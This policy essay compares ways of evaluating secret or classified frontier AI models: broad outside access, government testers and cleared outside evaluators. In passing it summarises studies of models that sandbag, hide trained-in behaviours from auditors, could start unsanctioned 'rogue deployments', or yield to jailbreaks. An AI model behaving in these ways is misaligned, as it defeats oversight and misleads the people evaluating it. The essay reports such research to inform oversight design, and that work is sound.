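The premise about the White House is a political forecast that fits the rules fairly well. Officials must keep the number of people in a special access program "reasonably small", and need-to-know lets them refuse people who already have clearances. However, evaluators are also kept out for reasons other than fear of leaks. A comment under *Model access for third parties* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models. Anthropic chose organisations that run critical software, so a safety group would not have qualified even with perfect security. Soon afterwards, access seemed to depend on American citizenship. Evaluators who spend heavily on security may therefore still be refused because officials are selecting for something else.

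These arguments apply most strongly when the whole model is classified. If the government classifies only the tests or one version, thousands of people can still study whatever remains on sale.

### Whether more people would find more

Kokotajlo's historical example is the worry among some Manhattan Project physicists that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. That small, secret group got the answer right, but he expects the people arguing over an AGI to calculate less and speculate more. He notes elsewhere in the essay that rocket engineers can rely on the laws of physics, while no known laws predict what goals a neural network will acquire in training. The people checking an AGI would therefore have to rely far more on judgement, which benefits more from criticism than calculation does.

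Some direct evidence suggests that wider discussion helps. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (July 2026), the METR researcher who ran the Frontier Risk Report recalls that for months only a "tiny silo" of METR staff could see the companies' full answers. METR also had to decide in advance which questions to ask, which made it harder to discover problems it had not thought of. Once the redactions were settled and the team could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. During METR's first embedded exercise at Anthropic, only one employee was in the silo, and he had to avoid showing what he knew in meetings with his own manager. This is one participant's account and does not record whether any conclusion changed, but it is probably the closest available test of Kokotajlo's claim.

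An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports Kokotajlo's argument less than it first appears to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones did. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. A small group did miss hidden behaviour, as Kokotajlo would expect. But after the game the two teams worked together on further methods, and found no strong evidence that these would have let the second team win. That team seems mainly to have lacked good methods. Extra people would help if they invented better ones, but this would take longer than simply having more people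 check the models.

### Ten thousand researchers

As a remedy, Kokotajlo proposes that chief executives publicly call training AGI in secret unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once their models passed agreed scores, companies would publish their best internal results. They would also publish a safety case, which explains why they think their systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. Most importantly for evaluators, at least 10,000 outside researchers would get heavily monitored API access to every model the company was still using internally.

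He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into analysing safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. He does not explain how he got this range. Dividing 10,000 researchers by a few dozen insiders gives roughly 200 to 400, which is within his range, but this counts part-time academics and full-time specialists equally. Opening the models to the 600 or so people in the 2025 field estimate would multiply the number of people by perhaps 12 to 25. The lower part of his range therefore looks reasonable, but the top would require thousands of researchers who had never worked on AI safety.

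Secrecy would also keep evaluators from using the model as a tool. *Model access for third parties* uses figures from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model. In the forecast for February 2029, the newest AI speeds up insiders' software research 84-fold, while models six months older speed up their users' research only 3.3-fold. The post says this gap is probably overstated, because outsiders do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up less. But if the forecast is roughly right, getting access a few months late could leave outside evaluators far too slow to keep up with insiders.

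### The 2026 transparency plan

In July 2026 the group went much further and called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this delay but does not predict it, and the delay depends on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Each would let the other see its AI research, and they would negotiate over anything that looked dangerous.

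The plan replaces monitored access for selected researchers with "total research transparency". As Planned Obsolescence summarises it, anyone could see nearly everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data would stay locked away, and so would the weights, even from the companies' own staff. To make theft harder, the data centres used for research would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second and publish a record of it. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer.

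The plan considers a more secretive alternative, in which researchers and auditors work inside a secure site. Auditors' reports could be published in redacted form, and finished weights would go to the data centres that serve users. Researchers could come and go, which is how the authors expect most algorithms to leak. Cleared evaluators would work on a classified model in much the same way. The plan rejects this alternative mainly because the public would have to trust a fairly small group to find every flaw in a safety case. The authors, who say they are not security experts, guess very roughly that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47% under the redacted alternative and 14% if nobody could leave the site or send messages out. If these guesses are anywhere near right, a state would have to impose extreme restrictions on its own researchers before secrecy protected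 most of its algorithms.

This plan would require governments and companies to give up a lot. The METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence likes the idea, but notes that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects to have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies might avoid tests likely to embarrass them if they could not keep the results private. The plan is in effect an argument against classifying a model, so a government that had already decided to classify its own would have little use for it.

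### What openness would give away

Many people object that openness helps rivals and thieves. Kokotajlo used to agree. He thought that openness would cause an intense race, that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power, and that the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

He gives three reasons for changing his mind. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He had also wrongly treated openness as a choice between releasing the weights and hiding everything. And he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, which he now thinks would tempt even well-meaning people. He says he is not confident in these views, and even less confident in his policy proposals.

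He argues that secrecy would keep the main facts from the American public but not from China, its intended target, which would learn them through spying and hacking. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which he says Stalin knew more about than Congress did. He cites no source, but the comparison is broadly fair. Soviet spies, most famously the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on detailed bomb designs, while officials briefed only a handful of congressional leaders.

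One famous failure does not show that secrecy always fails, and learning that a project exists is much easier than stealing what it has made. Kokotajlo accepts part of this, since he wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. His answer is strongest for safety cases and test scores, which a foreign intelligence service might well obtain but which would do little to help it build a better model. It is weaker for rivals without spies. Another American company, or a developer of open models, could learn from published results which research directions worked, use them to attract investors, and train its own model on answers collected through the API. Monitoring might catch a rival collecting answers, but a company can't withdraw ideas that its competitors have already read.

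### A few experts with deep access

Critics can also accept that few people would get access but argue that the right few would be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. People with only API access could do almost none of this, however many there were. Using this kind of access, a small team at METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

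The evidence that deep access helps with testing the model itself is mixed. The UK AISI team did best when it could retrain the models. But in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that clever prompting could work better than examining a model's internals. They gave 56 models hidden behaviours, trained them not to disclose these, and had an AI investigator try to identify them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat, and 58% with a tool that generated many varied prompts. Tools that used the models' internals raised its success from about 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups and made almost no difference on others. On the most resistant models, even the varied prompts barely helped. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and skilled people might get more out of the internals. Still, many outsiders trying different prompts could evidently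 find things that a few insiders would miss.

Deep access does not have to be limited to a few people. Companies could let outsiders retrain a model through an API without handing over the weights, although that would increase the risk of misuse.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris separates generating facts about a developer from analysing evidence that others have produced, and suspects that the two need quite different skills. This distinction makes it easier to settle how many people are needed to check the models. A small on-site team can establish how a company's monitoring works and publish the facts, and thousands of people can then argue about what those facts imply. If the evidence is classified, the small team has to do the analysis as well.

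### Tests that should stay secret

Some test questions are too dangerous to publish, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. An evaluator may therefore need to hide a test even from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expected this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

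This is a good reason to keep some tests secret, but not to classify the model. In 2025, Kokotajlo called for published scores and safety cases, neither of which has to include the test questions. American nuclear officials tested Claude in a classified setting in 2024 while it remained available to the public.

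## The view that government evaluators should do the testing

If some tests have to stay secret, the simplest arrangement might be to leave testing to officials who already handle secrets. People who favour this think cleared government staff could do the same job on a classified model as outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, and could judge some dangers that outsiders can't. They don't necessarily think the outside evaluators do bad work.

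### What officials bring to the job

To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how to build one and where amateurs usually fail. Much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it acknowledged that it had used only unclassified information in its nuclear tests and so could not assess some steps in weapons development. Cyber testing has a similar problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, knows about software flaws and hacking groups that nonprofits do not.

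The secrecy rules also favour officials, who can show a need-to-know more easily because testing by an agency is almost by definition a governmental function. They don't need a sponsor or a facility clearance for their employer. They may still need separate approval for a compartment or a special access program, but they avoid most of the obstacles that would stop a small nonprofit.

Officials could also have a legal right to see the model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups complained that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its pilot suggests that the groups have a point. They asked for mandatory, independent audits but did not insist that officials carry them out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for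 Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that the government must supply independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and could hand the work to approved private firms as one develops.

Government evaluators would also have few developers to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. If a state merged the labs into one project, there would be even fewer developers to check.

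The remaining argument is that government evaluators are more accountable to the public. Legislators can summon officials, inspectors general can investigate them, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint them. METR answers to its board and, less formally, to its donors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. An evaluator that many politicians distrust will have less influence, though these attacks don't show that anyone's tests are wrong. Public accountability is weaker if the model and its test results are both secret, because voters can't tell whether the testers did their job and only a few legislators can ask.

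### Nuclear-risk testing

The best evidence for official testing comes from the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has been testing Claude models since 2024. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum directing the department to develop ways of rapidly testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, with both classified and unclassified tests.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the nuclear agency, after probing the models, had drawn up a list of signs that distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and built a classifier, a program that sorts text, to flag the dangerous ones. In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier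 caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and flagged no harmless ones. Real conversations are messier, so it probably performs worse on them. Still, officials had used secret knowledge to help make a commercial product safer without publishing that knowledge, and it is hard to see how METR could have done the same.

Government evaluators are unusually well suited to testing models on nuclear weapons, because the government has had most of the expertise since the 1940s. They have no obvious advantage in testing for misalignment. Nobody has a classified archive on how neural networks come to deceive their operators, and the researchers who know most about it work mainly in companies, universities and groups such as Apollo.

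### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order that now governs much of the official testing of models' hacking ability. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up the process with advice from other parts of government. It works like this:

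1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, and use it to set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model should count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
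3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

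The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also provides for protecting the developer's secrets while the government has access, including through confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements.

The benchmarking process is classified, but the order does not classify the models. The developer of a covered frontier model may still sell it, describe it and let METR test it. This is a case of classified tests, the mildest kind of secrecy. An outside evaluator needs a clearance only to see the NSA's questions, threshold or scores.

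Officials are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That phrase is the only opening for outside evaluators in this part of the order, and it is a small one. The order does not define a researcher or specify when sharing is appropriate. It sets no deadline and creates no rights enforceable in court. If an assessment contains classified information, officials would have to give the researcher a security clearance or write an unclassified version. An NSA director could comply with the order by giving evaluators detailed findings on every covered model or by giving them nothing.

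The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence. But ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export control law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Developers will presumably remember that when deciding whether to volunteer a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such measures might affect companies' compliance with the order.

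The Research Service also lists gaps. Big developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Funding is uncertain because the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated. Federal systems would also attract hackers, because they would hold sensitive details about many companies' models. This last problem applies to official testing in general, since a central government tester might hold files on every developer, while a thief who broke into one embedded evaluator's files would learn about only one.

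Another limitation is the subject of the tests. The Research Service describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that deceived its operators but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

Outsiders still know little about how the process works. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The NSA's aims are clearer. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency had a key role in the program, but that its deputy director did not say which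 companies were taking part.

### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The order mentions CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only as one of several bodies to consult. But CAISI has wider experience of testing frontier models than any other US civilian agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

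Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do even when it would normally refuse. Evaluators outside government can get similar access, as METR did when OpenAI gave it the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But testing in classified environments, which the agreements support, is a government privilege. There, officials can use secret threat data and write down what they find.

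CAISI can also draw on specialists from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. The founding members in 2024 included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. Members give CAISI regular feedback, and evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. For a classified model, a task force like this might be the most practical way to bring together biologists, weapons designers and hackers, since most of them probably hold clearances already.

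The Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home within government for this work (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). It particularly praised the agreements for being voluntary, but this is also their weak point. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can presumably stop cooperating, so CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with its partners. The findings Nextgov/FCW cites as an example are about a Chinese model from DeepSeek, whose goodwill CAISI didn't need. CAISI judged that the model lagged on accuracy, security and cost.

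Some of CAISI's work does reach the public. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (The extra S is not a misprint. After the White House told agencies to say "Super Intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though many people still use the old name.)

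Capacity is a more basic problem. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a rule, developers could release models without a completed evaluation whenever CAISI lacked the staff or tools to finish on time. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of NIST. The bill would still leave regular audits to private organisations, under CAISI's supervision.

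### A government tester that publishes

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government tester can publish its work. Britain founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the science ministry and can draw on the intelligence services' expertise, but it publishes research under its staff's names, including the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues. It has also made Inspect, its evaluation software, available to anyone.

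The institute has disclosed more in some of its reports on commercial models than in others. In May 2024 it reported on five publicly available models but identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell which company had done worst. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. That November, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on a named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. The report covered biological and cyber capabilities, software development and safeguards. The American team found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models.

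So an official body can work with secret material and still tell the public a good deal. But the institute has been reporting on other organizations' products. An unflattering finding about Claude may annoy Anthropic, but it doesn't embarrass the British government or expose a weakness in one of its weapons. No one has tested whether the institute could publish as freely about a model that Britain controlled.

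The institute's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with companies, and no British law obliges an American developer to hand over a model before release. The American government can also restrict that access. Read literally, the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for the staff of an allied government, and the institute could see a classified model only with the American government's permission.

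### Federal examiners inside the companies

Several proposals in Congress would make voluntary testing a legal duty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described an early one, the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Developers who trained models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit them to an Energy Department program for testing before release. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework, in which she looks to a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

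The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within weeks. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes", though the testers would be part of the government (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

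Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this bill the strongest of the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. Its evaluators would test models before release and before a company used them internally, even if the company never released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. If it became law in January 2027, its examiners would start work around July 2028, by which time Aschenbrenner expected the government to be running its own project.

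*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, proposes a similar plan and describes the examiners in more detail. It compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to a developer's facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while the developer was still building the model. To limit political interference, the paper would restrict them to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions.

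The examiners would work from a public hazard scale, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. This is almost the reverse of Executive Order 14409, under which the threshold is secret. With a public scale, a developer or a university could at least argue that officials had put a model at the wrong level.

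| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | None in the order itself |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Models must go through testing first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval |
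| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for dangerous models |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | None described, but companies that hide risks could face penalties |

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to independent bodies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports FRONTIER, argues that a market of private verifiers would attract the best people, including engineers who used to work at the major AI companies. This is a serious objection to government testing. Federal examiners would have the authority to enter a company, but they would also need to understand how its models are trained, and engineers with that knowledge can earn far more in industry than in the civil service.

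### When the government runs the project

In nearly all these proposals, a government examiner tests a private company's model. If the state controls the model, the examiner and the people being examined work for the same government. The unsigned framework touches on this when it calls for documented risk assessments and independent tests before the military uses an AI system, as for any new weapon.

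*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the harder case, in which the United States moves all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The report draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise. The main safeguard it proposes is a board of technical experts with the power to approve or veto key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Congress would give the board this power by law, so that the project's managers could not simply overrule it.

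Two teams would help the board judge what it was told. One would audit how the project manages risk, going beyond the usual government oversight. The other would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. Its members would be separate from the people responsible for reducing the risk, because someone who has spent a year making a model safe is badly placed to estimate how safe it is.

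Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals (every quarter, say), whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 OpenAI's framework called for new tests at each doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. The project would set its reporting thresholds well below the level at which it would have to pause, to leave a margin for surprises.

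For urgent news, the report suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The report also suggests a formal dissent channel for staff who disagree with their managers. A representative would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve complaints, not just file them.

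This design is more careful than any the government has published for its own models. It would catch problems that the technical staff notice and the managers would rather ignore. It is less suited to catching mistakes that everyone in the project shares, which Kokotajlo fears most from a small, secret group. Congress could reduce that risk by giving some of the board's seats to researchers who had never worked for the project, though they would also need clearances.

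### Agencies that judge themselves

The usual objection to official testing is that it lets an agency judge its own work. In a mild version, one agency both writes a standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 on this ground, because the NSA's director controls both the threshold and the decision on whether a model meets it, and no outside experts can catch a mistake. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would escape designation, and nobody outside could point out the error because the threshold is secret. The NSA also has interests of its own. It hacks foreign networks, so a model that excels at hacking is a potential tool for the agency as well as a threat.

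The problem is worse with a state-controlled model, because the government would be judging a system it had built or was relying on. A test that found serious misalignment might delay a military program and embarrass the officials who had promised it. Without falsifying anything, those officials could give the testers too little time, define the task narrowly, or classify the result in a compartment that few people could access.

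The best reply is that a government can keep the testers of a model separate from its builders without using outside evaluators. The United States has made this kind of separation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to test new weapons independently of the people buying them. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and its staff routinely test classified systems. Private evaluators have conflicts of interest too, since they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which wants federally funded research centres to carry out the assessments, would leave the final decision to cleared agencies.

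This reply works fairly well against the complaint about the NSA. If either CAISI or the NSA wrote a threshold and the other applied it, the second agency would have a chance to notice a bad standard. The reply works less well when the White House wants a model in service, because executive agencies all answer to the president. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

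An independent office also needs enough people to do its work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 94 staff to 46. The law that created the office did not prevent the cut.

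## The view that selected outside evaluators should be cleared

Some people accept that certain models will be secret but doubt that any office inside the government can stay independent. They want to give a limited number of outsiders security clearances and let them do the testing.

If officials classify a whole model, outside evaluators can see it only if they are cleared. Clearance would also let groups such as METR and Apollo Research use secret threat data, which only officials can use now, alongside their experience with misalignment. And a cleared METR researcher wouldn't work for the agency waiting to use the model.

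In return for access, the government would choose which evaluators to clear, decide what each one needed to know and screen what they wrote. Most of the argument is about these terms, because under bad ones cleared outsiders would differ from government testers only in who employed them.

### Research centres as assessors

The most developed plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists paper of October 2026 that criticised the NSA's double role under Executive Order 14409. It relies on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, nonprofits or companies run under long-term contracts with a sponsoring agency. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors of frontier AI. The paper names four candidates:

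- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which does systems engineering for the Pentagon
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does mathematical and computing research for the NSA
- Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which develops defence technology
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which specialises in software and cybersecurity

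A centre would assess the model, and cleared agencies would make the final decision. The paper borrows this division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal government's program for approving cloud services.

The plan is attractive mainly because these centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, so they avoid most of the obstacles a small nonprofit would face. The paper admits that an extra assessor adds time and expense but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder problem, since the executive order allows at most 30 days.

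The paper is less clear about what the centres would assess. In one place it calls them assessors of "frontier AI evaluation standards", but elsewhere it says they would assess developers' models. If they only ran the NSA's tests, they could catch scoring mistakes but would have to accept a badly chosen threshold. To fix the problem the paper raises, they would also need to review the threshold.

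The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners", based on what an organisation does. If the criteria included safety testing as well as defending infrastructure, METR or a university group could at least apply, and could cite a public rule to dispute a refusal.

### How independent the centres are

The centres' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so the centres, unlike commercial auditors, don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Their independence is not complete, because MIT and Carnegie Mellon themselves accept research money from technology companies, but a centre has little obvious reason to want a particular model to pass.

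Independence from the government is harder to establish. Federal rules require the centres to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest, but also to disclose their activities fully to their sponsor. At the Pentagon, Gallo notes, the primary sponsor must approve all of a centre's work before it goes on contract, so a centre that suspected a military model of deceiving its operators couldn't decide on its own to investigate. METR has more freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

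The choice of centre also matters. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs its computing centre for the NSA, so having that centre check the NSA's threshold would mean asking a contractor to correct its main customer. The other three candidates have different sponsors within the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA. A centre sponsored by another department would have more distance from the NSA. The Energy Department sponsors 16 of the 41 centres, and NIST sponsors one.

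An FFRDC contract runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Such long relationships probably make it easier to deliver an unwelcome technical finding, because one report is unlikely to end the contract. They also leave a centre with the same dominant customer for decades. The four candidates look independent enough to tell the NSA that a benchmark is flawed, but they seem less likely to tell the Pentagon that its most important model is unsafe and to persist if the Pentagon disagrees.

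### Whether they have the skills

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, says that assessors replicating a developer's tests should have technical skill in AI, expertise in the relevant risk area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and the ability to handle the statistics. It adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that outside help may be especially valuable in classified areas where developers lack data.

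The four centres are a good match for hacking tests, because they have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that run the executive order's benchmarking. But none of them is known for the kind of misalignment testing that Apollo and METR do, and good engineers can't learn it in a month. Even specialists at the UK AI Security Institute struggled to spot sandbagging models.

The centres could hire people who know the subject, because contractors employ the staff and many federal limits on pay and hiring therefore don't apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, partly to measure and evaluate models, and argues that it could compete with industry for staff. It could certainly offer more than the civil service, but matching the leading AI companies would be difficult.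 Before creating such a centre, the sponsor would also have to show that neither government nor existing contractors could meet the need as effectively, which becomes harder to argue as groups like METR grow.

Combining the centres and the specialists seems more promising than choosing between them. Lincoln Laboratory could supply the secure rooms and computers. Because it is already a cleared contractor, it could also sponsor METR or Apollo for a facility clearance so that their evaluators could design the misalignment tests. The evaluators would still need personal clearances, and the Pentagon would have to approve the work.

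Academics have a related route through University Affiliated Research Centers. The Pentagon sponsors 15 of these centers, which are part of universities, must include education in their mission, and can compete for outside contracts more freely than FFRDCs. The Pentagon also oversees them less closely. A university group that studies model internals might fit better there than in a weapons laboratory.

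### What JASON shows about membership and money

The government has let outsiders examine secret or sensitive systems before, on very different terms:

| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs | The contractor, for work the sponsor approves | Mainly the sponsoring agency | Usually what the sponsor agrees to release |
| JASON | Its existing members | The agencies that commission studies | Unclassified reports, if the sponsor releases them |
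| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The Board's letters and recommendations, without protected information |
| FedRAMP assessors | The cloud company, from an accredited list | The cloud company | Which services the government has approved, but not the full assessments |

JASON is the closest of these to a group of independent researchers with clearances. A Reuters special report reposted by WNU Editor (2019) describes it as about 60 leading scientists with top-secret clearances who spend each summer in La Jolla, California, working on studies for the Pentagon and other agencies. The group had produced hundreds of studies over 60 years. Most members are university professors, so they don't depend on JASON for their careers.

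JASON also chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pressed it to accept candidates that DARPA had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it. The group kept control of its membership only because another Pentagon office took over the contract.

On 28 March 2019 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, moved to end the arrangement. The public learned of it on 9 April, when a congressman asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration about it at a hearing (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). The Pentagon said it no longer needed the group's advice, but other agencies did, and they had been commissioning their studies through the Pentagon's contract, so Griffin's decision affected them too. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) reported that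 the future of two studies the nuclear agency was trying to commission was now uncertain. JASON's vice chair, Ellen Williams, warned that the group might effectively disband after its spring meeting and would then be unlikely to recover, International Business Times reported.

The nuclear agency rescued JASON with a short contract that ran to the end of January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). In May 2019, 28 members of Congress asked the Pentagon for an explanation (Leone, *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*, 2019). That December, Congress used the annual defence act to direct the Pentagon to reach an arrangement with JASON for national security studies (Lobner, 2019).

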